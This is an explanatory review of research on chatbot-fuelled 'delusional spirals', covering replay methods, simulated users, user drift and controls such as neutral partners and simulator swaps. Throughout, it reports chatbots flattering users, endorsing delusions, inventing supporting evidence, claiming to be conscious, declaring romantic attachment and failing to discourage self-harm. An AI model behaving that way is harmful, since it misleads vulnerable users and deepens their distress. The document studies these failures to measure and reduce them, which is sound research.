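In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) kept Kimi-K2 as the simulated user and compared two ways of reaching the same chatbot. They compared the app or website that most people use with the application programming interface (API) that researchers usually use for testing, which lets software send messages to the model directly. They ran 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of GPT-4o and GPT-5 through each route, 56 in all, and two people graded every turn.

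GPT-4o's negative behaviours, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, were nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app, and its positive behaviours, such as pushback, were one-eighth as intense. In the app, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in August and again in October, and found that its behaviour had reversed completely under the same model name.

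With only 14 conversations per combination and a user who reacts to each reply, small early differences could have grown into large ones. But the result still suggests a risk for same-model replays. Brooks used ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, so a researcher who reruns his conversation through the API under the same model name may be swapping the model without knowing it.

### Personas from Reddit posts

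*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) built its simulated users from real people's writing. One group was 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations or feeling unreal. The comparison group had posted in communities about subjects like cooking and physics. The researchers matched the groups as closely as possible on how much they posted, their style and their topics. GPT-5-nano then read five posts by each person and played that person in a 34-turn conversation.

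The posts date from April 2019 or earlier, more than three years before ChatGPT's release, so these personas can't reflect the effects of talking to it. This avoids the look-ahead bias that a profile drawn from a spiral log would risk.

A classifier rated, from 0 to 1, how much each turn resembled posts from the first group's communities. The table shows the average change per turn.

| Chatbot | Users from delusion-related communities | Comparison users |
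|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.013 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.014 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.012 |

The signs of the trends are more informative than their sizes, because with an average of 0.75, a steady rise of 0.021 per turn over 34 turns would put GPT-5 past the top of the scale by the end. Still, changing the user reverses the direction of the trend, while changing the chatbot has hardly any effect.

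Shimgekar and colleagues conclude that chatbots can amplify delusion-related language, but the table would fit equally well if only the simulator amplified it. GPT-5-nano wrote every user's messages, and five posts about feeling unreal may keep steering it back to that subject whatever the chatbot says. The classifier may also respond to the topic, since it was trained to distinguish these communities from ones about cooking and physics.

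A second experiment provides better evidence for the chatbot's influence. The researchers gave the chatbot the score of the user's latest message, and scores then fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. Because the users were the same, the change must have started with the chatbot. However, the classifier scored the chatbot's turns as well as the user's, so part of the fall could be the chatbot's own language becoming more sober.

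### The same person with and without a delusion

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled user swap in *Lost in Delusion*. They collected 40 reports of people whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced, and had Claude Opus 4.6 recombine features of these cases into 30 personas. Some personas become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, some think it is conscious or divine, and some believe they have a spiritual mission.

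Each persona has two versions, only one of which has a delusion. Both have the same background, begin with the same messages, become distressed on the same schedule, and mention harming themselves or someone else in the last four of the 16 turns. Qwen3.6-27B played the users in 4,200 conversations with six chatbots.

When the simulated user was delusional, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller models in 53–61%. All six stayed below 6% when the user was not delusional, but this comparison is not very informative because such a user offers little to confirm.

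A fairer measure is whether the chatbot urged the user to get help, since both versions of the user needed it. During the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B did so at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B did so more often when the user was delusional. The same change of user therefore had opposite effects on different chatbots, which is an interaction in the sense of the four-cell table.

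The models failed despite recognising the distress. When told to assess it before replying, the models rated it as at least moderate in 88% or more of the final turns, with or without a delusion. With delusional users, a chatbot was less likely to intervene the longer it had accepted the user's premises (correlation −0.44). Without a delusion, the correlation was slightly positive (0.26). Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise makes a later intervention harder. That is plausible, but a model that is bad at recognising delusions would produce the same correlation.

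With this design, researchers can attribute a difference in the chatbot's behaviour to the delusion, or at least to the way Qwen expresses one. They can't conclude that the chatbot caused the delusion, because the prompt supplies the belief and makes it more prominent as the user's distress grows. The two versions of the user also receive different replies after the shared opening, so later differences include the effects of earlier ones.

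### Real conversations, one reply at a time

Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, with no simulated users. Brooks was among those who helped find participants. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, and checked for 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be conscious or discouraging self-harm.

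DelusionEval is a fixed-prefix replay, so the tested model's replies never affect what comes next. GPT-5.1 scores each one.

The table gives the share of replies with each behaviour, in conversations selected for that behaviour.

| | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents itself as conscious | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
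| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |

The models differed greatly even when given identical histories, so a chatbot that has joined in a delusion does not have to continue. Newer or larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini on the four delusion-related behaviours combined.

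Some of the 16 behaviours are harmless in themselves. One reply counted as "positive affirmation" congratulated a user on 30 days without alcohol or drugs. The overall sycophancy score therefore mixes ordinary kindness with flattery, and the more specific behaviours in the table are easier to interpret.

Like any fixed-prefix replay, DelusionEval can't show whether GPT-5.4 would have got into these conversations. It also can't swap the user. Its newest models and the GPT-5.5 in Aquilina and colleagues' study predate the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models that Huang used as simulated users, so none of these scores apply to that generation of chatbots.

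### Conversations chosen because they went badly

The original chatbots averaged 86.2% across the four delusion-related behaviours, while the rerun GPT-4o averaged 50.3%, even though GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. Moore and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their selection of harmful conversations. For each behaviour, they started with the 10% of conversation windows where it was most frequent, added windows where it was less frequent if there were too few, and kept only those where people could clearly see it.

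For example, suppose each of a chatbot's replies has a 30% chance of endorsing a delusion, whatever the conversation, and each window contains ten replies. By chance, some windows will contain five or six endorsements, and the top tenth of windows will average about 56%. If a researcher reruns the chatbot on those windows, the rate will fall back to about 30%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

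Some conversations in the real logs were surely worse than others for reasons other than chance, so selection may not explain the entire 36-point gap. The original chatbot may have had instructions from the app or memories of earlier conversations that the replay lacks, and it may have been a different version of GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues confirmed that such differences matter, but in their test GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the app, which would narrow the gap.

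The original replies that came from other models can't explain the gap either. About 64% of the replies in the selected windows came from GPT-4o, and the source of another 26% is unknown. If the delusion-related windows had the same mix, and every reply not known to be from GPT-4o showed the behaviour, GPT-4o's rate in the logs would still have been about 78%.

The rerun GPT-4o is therefore a fairer baseline for newer models than the logs are. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6% on the same four behaviours. That is an improvement of 71 points over the logs but only 35 over the rerun GPT-4o, so about half of the apparent improvement occurred without a change of model.

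Anyone who picks out a troubling log and replays it faces the same error. If there are enough chatbot replies, a researcher can reduce the error by using the odd-numbered replies to choose windows and the even-numbered ones to calculate the baseline.

### Longer histories

Twenty messages are a tiny part of a spiral like Brooks's, so Moore and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% without the extra messages to 41.1% with 350 of them.

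A longer history might simply contain more bad replies for the model to imitate, so the researchers estimated the effect of length separately from the effect of how often the original chatbot had shown the behaviour. An extra 100 messages still raised the rate of the delusion-related behaviours by about 4 percentage points and the rate of expressions of affection or special connection by about 6, and lowered the rate of attempts to discourage harm by about 4. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

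Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, and long conversations may differ from the rest in other ways. The direction of the effect is still a reason to doubt safety scores from short replays, including the simulated conversations of 12 to 34 turns described above.

### Influence in both directions

The logs behind DelusionEval come from Moore and colleagues' earlier study of 19 people and 391,562 messages. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as conscious in 21.2% of theirs. More than 80% of the chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy. Claims of consciousness and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. They may have kept people talking, or they may have taken time to appear.

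Everyone in the study had spiralled, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm, many of them through a support group, and excluded logs that showed no delusions. Without logs from people who used the same chatbots and came to no harm, we can't tell whether sycophancy in 80% of messages is unusual. The study describes the original pairing in the four-cell table in great detail but has no data for the other three cells.

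The Dynamics of Delusion tries to get further with the order of the messages in these logs. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, and a statistical model then predicted these labels. For the user's next message,

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

where α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is that of the user's own. Each z jumps when a delusional message appears and then fades. The two β values measure how strongly these influences act. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's next message.

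In the table, the half-life is how many later messages the affected party sends before the influence falls by half. The last column converts the average influence over all messages into a multiple of the odds.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
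| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user has a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but most of that effect fades after one reply. The chatbot's influence on the user starts out weaker but is larger by the third turn. The chatbot's earlier messages affect its own later ones most, because their influence lasts long enough to build up. This suggests a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages may sustain a spiral more than its agreement with the user does.

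The two-way model in *The Dynamics of Delusion* fits better, which is good evidence that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's messages, but weaker evidence that they cause them. A third factor, such as a return to a favourite topic, could affect both. The labelling may also have strengthened the link, because the language model that labelled each message saw the three messages before it. For example, it might have labelled a user's "exactly" as a delusion only because of what the chatbot had just said.

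### Is it the model or the user?

If each party feeds the other, the question may not have a single answer. Suppose a user introduces a strange idea with a strength of 1. The chatbot returns it at b times the strength it received, the user returns that at a times its strength, and so on. The user's contributions add up to

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1 / (1 − ab)

With a = b = 0.9, the total is 5.3. Replacing the chatbot with one half as responsive (b = 0.45) lowers the total to 1.7, and so does replacing the user with one half as responsive. Replacing both lowers it to 1.25. Either swap alone removes most of the spiral, so a researcher who tried only one could confidently blame whichever party they replaced.

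Using the same calculation as in the four-cell table, nearly 80% of the rise from 1.25 to 5.3 comes from the interaction between chatbot and user, so it makes little sense here to ask what percentage of the spiral was the chatbot's fault. We can still say what would have happened with a different chatbot, which is usually what a developer needs to know, and separately what would have happened with a different user.

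### A perfectly rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows that a user can spiral without reasoning badly. Its simulated user is a short mathematical model rather than a language model, and it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

In their example, the user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts at 50%. In the simulation, the truth is that they are safe. Each round has four steps:

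1. The user voices an opinion. The chance of saying "dangerous" equals the user's current belief that vaccines are dangerous.
2. The chatbot sees two new pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user updates on the report as if the chatbot were impartial.

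Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds on the falsehood by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, which the researchers call a catastrophic spiral, the user needs 12 more reports for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (0.4 / 0.6)¹², or about 0.8%. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, half of the simulated conversations ended in a spiral. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

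The cause is a feedback loop. A user who leans slightly towards "dangerous" says so more often, receives more support for it, and leans further. To confirm this, Chandra and colleagues tried a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but always fewer than the sycophantic one.

Forbidding the chatbot to lie reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The chance that at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports the false claim that vaccines are dangerous is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. A sycophantic chatbot can pick such a piece, when there is one, each time the user says "dangerous". The user then sees evidence of danger in 64% of those rounds, but would expect it in at most 40% if vaccines were safe.

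Warning the user also helps only partly. An informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often, spirals much less. But when between 10% and 50% of the replies are sycophantic, informed users still spiral more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy becomes easier to detect. For an informed user, a chatbot that selects true facts is more dangerous than one that invents them, probably because the selection is harder to notice.

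In this simulation, the spirals are clearly due to the chatbot's sycophancy. The user starts with no delusion and makes no error of logic, and replacing the sycophantic chatbot with an impartial one almost eliminates the spirals. This doesn't prove that sycophancy caused any particular real spiral, since people differ from this user in many ways. But it means that a log of a spiral is not by itself evidence of a vulnerable or irrational user.

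Chance also plays a large part. The same user, talking to the same sycophantic chatbot, comes to believe the truth in some runs and the falsehood in others.

In Chandra and colleagues' formal model, the chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so any persistence in a spiral has to come from the user's beliefs. In the logs, however, the strongest persistence came from the chatbot's own earlier messages. A researcher could test this by replaying a conversation with the user's messages but without the chatbot's earlier replies in its context. If the chatbot then stopped endorsing the theory, its own replies were probably sustaining the spiral.

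### Which simulated users resemble people who spiralled?

None of the studies above compared its simulated users with the logs of people who had spiralled. A clinician wrote and reviewed the messages in psychosis-bench. In their overview of earlier evaluations, Moore and colleagues list psychosis-bench, Spiral-Bench and the study by Kirgis and colleagues as not using real conversations.

Shimgekar and colleagues compared their simulated users with real people only in writing style. On a set of standard language measures, the simulated messages correlated at 0.75–0.80 with the same person's Reddit posts and at 0.61–0.70 with a random person's. The comparison doesn't measure how that person would react to praise from a chatbot. Two raters with clinical training checked a sample of Aquilina and colleagues' simulated messages. They largely agreed with the intended level of distress and agreed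 moderately on whether a delusion was present, which shows that the simulator followed its instructions. Aquilina and colleagues describe the messages as stylised compared with real chats.

DelusionEval uses messages from real people who went through delusional spirals, but these users can't react to a new chatbot. Moore and colleagues left out live conversations with real or simulated users because such an experiment was too difficult to design.

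The Dynamics of Delusion recommends training simulators on real delusional conversations. Researchers could also use its statistical model to check a simulated user. They would run the simulated user live with a chatbot like those in the logs, label every message in the same way, and estimate the same four influences. In the logs, the chatbot's influence on the user had a strength of 1.25 and a half-life of 0.81 messages. If that strength were near zero for the simulated user, a flattering chatbot would look harmless, and if the half-life were ten messages, an occasional lapse by the chatbot would look like the start of a spiral.

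Even if the simulated users matched these logs perfectly, they would represent only the 19 people in them, all of whom spiralled. To simulate a typical user of the same chatbot, the simulator would also have to match people who received similar flattery and lost interest.

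## Testing whether the simulator itself produces the pattern

When a spiral appears in a replay, the simulated user may have caused it. Both parties are language models, and two language models can fall into striking patterns with no person involved.

### Two chatbots and no user

In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher describes letting copies of Claude talk freely to each other. Nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness and philosophy almost at once, moved on to escalating gratitude, and ended in what Anthropic, Claude's developer, calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. According to a passage quoted in Nautilus, this state emerged in Claude Opus 4 without training intended to produce it.

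Some models from other developers also turn mystical when talking to a copy of themselves. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations between two copies of the same model, with no task and "Hello!" as the opening line. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the mystical stage within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The exact timing is uncertain because Sonnet 4.5 also judged which stage each conversation had reached, but a separate measure of the messages' meaning also distinguished the mystical endings.

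Different models also settle on different subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises tests with 200 such conversations per model. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%), "performativity" for Opus 4.6 (46%) and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%).

Real people also talk to chatbots about awakening, consciousness and similar themes. All 19 people in Moore and colleagues' spiral logs did so at least four times. The topic of a replay therefore doesn't show whether the simulator produced the pattern. A better test is to run the target model with a copy of itself, and the simulator with a copy of itself, both without a profile. If the replay ends up like one of these conversations, the profile may have had little effect on the outcome.

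*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* made this comparison for debates on 20 controversial topics. It placed each model's last message on a scale from 0, where the model ends up when debating a copy of itself, to 1, where its partner ends up when debating its own copy. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 of the way towards its partners, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.27. Haiku's partners commented more on the conversation itself, while the partners of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering.

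An easily influenced simulator may therefore copy the target model's flattery, and one that is hard to influence may pass its own flattery on to the target model. In either case, the transcript contains flattery from both models.

### Six ways to produce or hide a pattern

| What the simulated user does | Sign that gives it away |
|---|---|
| Follows an instruction to show the pattern | The pattern is about equally common with every chatbot |
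| Agrees too readily | It accepts a claim in one run and the opposite claim in another |
| Mirrors its partner | Its tone follows the chatbot's more closely than real users' tone does |
| Corrects its partner | It objects to false claims much more than to true ones, even when the false claim is its own |
| Never leaves | Nearly every conversation reaches the turn limit |
| Becomes a different person | Facts about its past depend on which chatbot it talked to |

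For example, the simulated shoppers whom Tennenholtz and colleagues labelled "ends frustrated" were following instructions, since they became frustrated about equally often with every assistant.

Agreeing and mirroring are easy to confuse, and assistant bias encourages both. To tell them apart, the researcher can have a chatbot endorse the user's theory in a flat, dry tone. A simulator that agrees too readily will accept the endorsement, while one that mostly mirrors will become flat and dry too. People also agree and mirror, so the researcher needs real logs to judge whether the simulator does either too much.

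A simulated user that corrects the chatbot usually hides a spiral, as when Huang's simulated users refuted the claims they were supposed to hold. But if a study is testing whether a chatbot becomes defensive, such corrections could cause the defensiveness.

A simulated user can affect the result as much by staying too long as by anything it writes. Nautilus quotes a description of conversations in which two copies of Claude discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, as usual, but stopped after about seven turns, typically without reaching the bliss state. When a pattern develops late, the researcher should check how many replays show it before most real users would have left.

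### The same persona, two different people

The last row of the table describes user drift, which is hard to notice because each message can look realistic. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who tries two health coaches. One coach discusses his exercise and physical condition in technical terms, and the other speaks in generalities. The simulator may portray him as a serious athlete in the first conversation and as someone who rarely exercises in the second. If he is more satisfied with the second coach, the reason may be that the coach is better or that the simulated man in that conversation is easier to please.

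A language model generates text that fits what came before. The profile gives only an age and sex, so the model fills in the rest of the person based on the coach's messages. In its training text, people who receive technical advice about exercise are often athletes, so a technical coach may lead the model to simulate a fitter user. A real man's fitness would not depend on which coach a researcher assigned him. Lin and colleagues therefore compare these simulations to observational studies, in which different kinds of people choose different coaches, rather than to randomised experiments.

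Suppose the bookkeeper's profile doesn't mention whether she always wanted to be an inventor, and a researcher runs it with a flattering chatbot and a sober one. These numbers are invented:

| | Flattering chatbot | Sober chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users who always wanted to be inventors | 60% | 20% |
| Would-be inventors who end up claiming a new theory | 70% | 50% |
| Others who end up claiming one | 20% | 10% |
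| All simulated users who claim one | 50% | 18% |

The flattering chatbot raises the rate by 20 points among would-be inventors and by 10 among everyone else, so its true effect on any mix of these people is between 10 and 20 points. It appears to raise the rate by 32 points because it also talked to more would-be inventors.

Lin and colleagues' formula separates the two parts. Let μ(a, b) be the average outcome with chatbot a among the kind of people that the simulator produces with chatbot b, where 1 is the flattering chatbot and 0 the sober one. Then

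apparent effect = μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 0)

bias = ½ [μ(1, 1) − μ(1, 0)] + ½ [μ(0, 1) − μ(0, 0)]

true effect = apparent effect − bias

Each bracket in the second line keeps the chatbot the same and changes only the people. With the flattering chatbot, 50% of its own mix of people claim a theory, but only 30% of the sober chatbot's mix would. With the sober chatbot, 34% of the flattering chatbot's mix would claim one, compared with 18% of its own. The bias is half of 20 plus half of 16, or 18 points. Subtracting that from the raw gap of 32 points (50 minus 18) leaves a true effect of 14. Drift can also make an effect look smaller, for example if the flattering chatbot brought out people who were harder to impress.

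This affects the model swap in the four-cell table most directly, because the two cells in a row are supposed to contain the same user. It can also distort a swapped-user replay. A researcher who changes "trusts easily" to "sceptical" may get a user who is also better educated, and then attribute the whole difference to trust.

Drift occurs when the simulator changes who the bookkeeper was before the conversation started, for example by giving her a physics degree with one chatbot but not with the other. It differs from persuasion, the effect under study, in which she becomes convinced of a theory during the conversation.

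### Negative controls

Researchers can't see everything the simulator has assumed about a user, but they can ask the simulated user negative-control questions, whose answers the chatbot should not be able to change. Lin and colleagues asked about citizenship, race and politics, among other things. A question about the bookkeeper's childhood ambitions would be more useful than one about her eye colour, because eye colour tells us little about who might be taken in by a theory of gravity.

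The researchers compared the answers in the two conditions using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × sum over answers of |P(answer | condition 1) − P(answer | condition 0)|

The distance is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they have no answers in common. In the invented example, 60% of simulated users with one chatbot and 20% with the other say yes to the question about wanting to be an inventor, so the distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4.

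Lin and colleagues note that the estimated distance is usually above zero even without drift, because two small samples rarely match exactly. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, chance alone gives an average distance of about 0.10 with 30 conversations per condition and 0.25 with five conversations. For a question with five equally common answers and 30 conversations per condition, the average is about 0.2. Averaging over more simulated users doesn't lower this average, because the distance for each user can't be negative. A practical solution is to measure the distance with the same chatbot in both conditions. The distance between two different chatbots is evidence of drift only if it is clearly larger.

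### Repairing the profile

Lin and colleagues try to reduce drift by filling in the profile a little at a time:

1. Start with a short profile and run it many times in both conditions.
2. Ask the control questions after each conversation, each in a separate copy so that the answers don't influence one another.
3. Calculate the distance for each simulated user and average over users.
4. If the average is too high, ask the simulated users in both conditions for more facts about themselves. For each profile, pool the answers from the two conditions, pick a set at random, and add it to the profile used in both.
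5. Start new conversations with the longer profile, and repeat until the distance is small enough or the budget runs out.

Drawing from both conditions avoids favouring the kind of person that one chatbot brings out. Lin and colleagues don't add everything at once, because long profiles cost more, models follow long prompts less well, and every fixed detail narrows the range of simulated people.

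The test used Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 3 4B, GPT-OSS 20B and two versions of Qwen3 30B as simulators. In a survey, simulated users read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then rated how much of a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In two other settings, they asked a chatbot for a book or a film, and it discussed one title with a positive or negative slant. Profiles initially contained only age and sex. Most simulators were run with 100 users and 30 trials per user, but Gemini 3 Flash was run with only ten users and five trials per user, so its distances are much noisier.

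Before any repair, the control answers differed substantially between conditions for most simulators. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 4B showed very little difference in the film setting. Lin and colleagues think these older, smaller models are worse at guessing who a user must be. If so, a more capable simulator may drift more.

Adding facts steadily reduced the distance in the later rounds of the survey. With chatbots, the distance fell for Gemma 4 31B on both books and films but hardly changed for GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma 4 31B was also best at recalling its profile after the conversation, which makes sense because added facts can't help if the simulator doesn't retain them.

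For several simulators in the survey, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the first demographic facts added to the profile (region, income, education and marital status) increased the distance, so more demographic detail does not necessarily make a profile more stable. Similarly, in statistics, adjusting for some background factors but not others can increase a bias. Adding religion and religious attendance tended to reduce the distance, and it fell further with questions chosen for the topic, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants.

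The measured effect of the statements and chatbots also shifted during the first few rounds and then settled. This suggests that drift had been distorting the measurement, but without results from people we can't tell whether it settled at the right value. Part of the fall in distance may also be an artefact, because simulated users answer more predictably as their profiles become more specific, which reduces the distance due to chance. For a yes-or-no question where 95% of answers agree, that chance distance is only about 0.04 with 30 trials.

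Some of the questions may also be poor controls. One survey control was a question about how high a priority terrorism should be, and it came shortly after half of the simulated users had read a statement about national security. That statement could change a real person's answer. In the book and film settings, the researchers added facts to the profiles that included the user's mood that day, which a conversation can also change. Fixing such answers in both conditions could remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

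For a spiral, this could bring back look-ahead bias, for example if the researcher asks the bookkeeper after 50 flattering messages what she believes about gravity. Questions about her education or earlier hobbies are safer.

### A neutral partner

Even a stable simulated user may bring the pattern along. A same-model replay is the first check, but even if the logged pattern returns, the simulator could be producing it with any partner. The next step is to remove the target model:

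1. Write a partner that answers questions briefly and acknowledges other messages, without praise, criticism or ideas of its own.
2. Run the same simulated user with this partner for as many turns as in the replay.
3. Score only the simulated user's messages.

If the bookkeeper still develops a new theory of gravity, the simulator is producing it. If she doesn't, the simulator may still strengthen a theory that the target model introduces. The reverse test, in which a scripted user asks ordinary questions, shows whether the target model escalates on its own.

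However, a partner with no opinions can still affect the simulator. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users 500 long booking tasks with ordered alternatives, such as trying several car models until one was available. A script decided which bookings succeeded, so nearly all mistakes came from the simulator. The researchers changed only how the assistant worded its replies. The table shows how often Qwen3 235B, playing the user, followed the whole task correctly.

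| What the assistant's replies contain | Ordinary prompt | With a running record |
|---|---|---|
| The task and whether it succeeded | 62.8% | 96.0% |
| Only success or failure | 72.6% | 93.2% |
| The details of the latest attempt | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Everything tried so far | 82.0% | 90.6% |
| The latest attempt, plus suggestions after a failure | 90.0% | 93.4% |

When the assistant repeated the details, the simulated user could use the replies as a memory. When it didn't, the simulated user sometimes gave up on getting a taxi, which happened with three of the five models. To address this, Teja and colleagues had the simulator keep a record of its current task, what it had tried, what happened and what to do next. This cut the standard deviation across the five styles from 12.4 points to 2.0, but with the smaller Qwen3 32B, the success rate fell from 25.2% to 16.8%.

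A chatbot in a spiral often restates the user's theory, which could help a forgetful simulator remember it. With a terse neutral partner, the theory might disappear only because the simulator forgot it. Using two neutral partners, one terse and one that summarises what the user has said, would help rule this out.

### Suggestive lines and first moves

To test whether the profile is producing the pattern, the researcher can mark every line that names the pattern or makes it likely, such as "sees the assistant as a research partner", then run the replay with and without those lines. If the pattern fades without them, restoring them one at a time shows which ones matter. Replacing a marked line with a neutral fact from before the conversation is safer than deleting it, because the simulator will fill any gap with its own assumptions.

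A researcher could also check who escalates first. For the gravity theory, the escalations might include calling an idea original, calling it a theory, claiming that it overturns physics and suggesting an email to a university. The researcher would record whether the user or the chatbot made each move first, repeat this over many replays, and compare each side's share of first moves with its share in the log. If the chatbot made most of the first moves in the log but the simulated user makes most of them in the replays, the simulator is probably producing the pattern, even if the conversations end in the same belief.

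A chatbot can invite a grand claim by asking what an idea might mean for science, so a user who makes the first such claim didn't necessarily cause the pattern. Identifying who went first also depends on a single label in each conversation. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a majority of human raters confirmed only about two-thirds of the user messages that a language model had labelled as endorsing a delusion. One wrong label early in a conversation could make the user seem to have gone first, so a person should check the messages that determine who is counted as going first.

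A looser measure covers the next few messages. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. A researcher could calculate such ratios for both the logs and the replays, measuring how often the chatbot follows the user and how often the user follows the chatbot. If simulated users follow the chatbot's declarations with their own much more often than real users do, mirroring is a likely reason.

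### Exchanging the simulator

The remaining control is to give the same profile to a different language model. Only the model should change, since the two spiral benchmarks that disagreed about Claude Sonnet 4 also used very different characters. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) made this swap in a test of sycophancy. Each simulated user has a profile, a texting style and a plan for applying pressure over five messages. One score measures whether the assistant gives in or flatters the user more than the evidence supports. The other measures whether it distorts or fails to acknowledge what the user has shared.

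The researchers tested three assistants with three simulators, using 100 scenarios for each score. The simulators appear from weakest to strongest.

| Assistant | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as user | Gemma-4-26B as user | GPT-6-Astra as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sycophancy failures** | | | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 70% | 72% |
| GLM 5.3 | 57% | 62% | 64% |
| **Acknowledgement failures** | | | |
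| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% | 54% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3 | 10% | 12% | 31% |

Sycophancy barely changed between the weakest and the strongest simulator, although each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so modest differences could have gone unnoticed. Acknowledgement failures rose by 21–25 points. Pulipaka and colleagues examined 28 scenarios in which DeepSeek passed with the weakest simulator and failed with the strongest. In these, GPT-6-Astra raised the personal stakes, returned to painful feelings over several messages and pressed for blunt verdicts on people, whereas the weakest simulator asked cleaner, more analytical questions.

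The plan may explain why the two scores behaved differently. It gives every simulator the same arguments and pressure that make an assistant give in, but leaves more of the emotional expression to the simulator. The sycophancy score may therefore have been stable largely because of the shared plan, and that stability might not hold in a spiral replay where the amount of pressure depends on the simulator.

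Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that their usual simulator probably underestimates acknowledgement failures. That is right if people express their feelings more like GPT-6-Astra than like the usual simulator, but this comparison did not include real people. The differences between assistants were more consistent across simulators than the failure rates were. Gemini failed to acknowledge users more often than GLM with all three simulators, by 30, 42 and 32 points.

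*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports another case in which one score stayed stable while another changed. Having the simulated customer write in Chinese instead of English made no clear difference to how often agents succeeded at retail tasks, but it changed how often one agent's behaviour broke down during a task by a factor of two to ten. When Chen repeated the test with airline tasks, the effect of language reversed. Researchers who swap simulators should therefore measure the pattern they are studying each time, rather than rely on a stable success rate.

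Swapping the simulator also requires many runs, because conversations vary a lot even with the same simulator. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 200 scenarios three times with each assistant. Overall sycophancy rates varied by only 3–5 points, but 49–62% of the sycophancy scenarios got the same verdict all three times. A model that compared the transcripts attributed 69% of the differences to the simulator, 21% to the assistant and 10% to both. A pattern that disappears in a single replay with a new simulator might therefore also have disappeared in another run with the old one.

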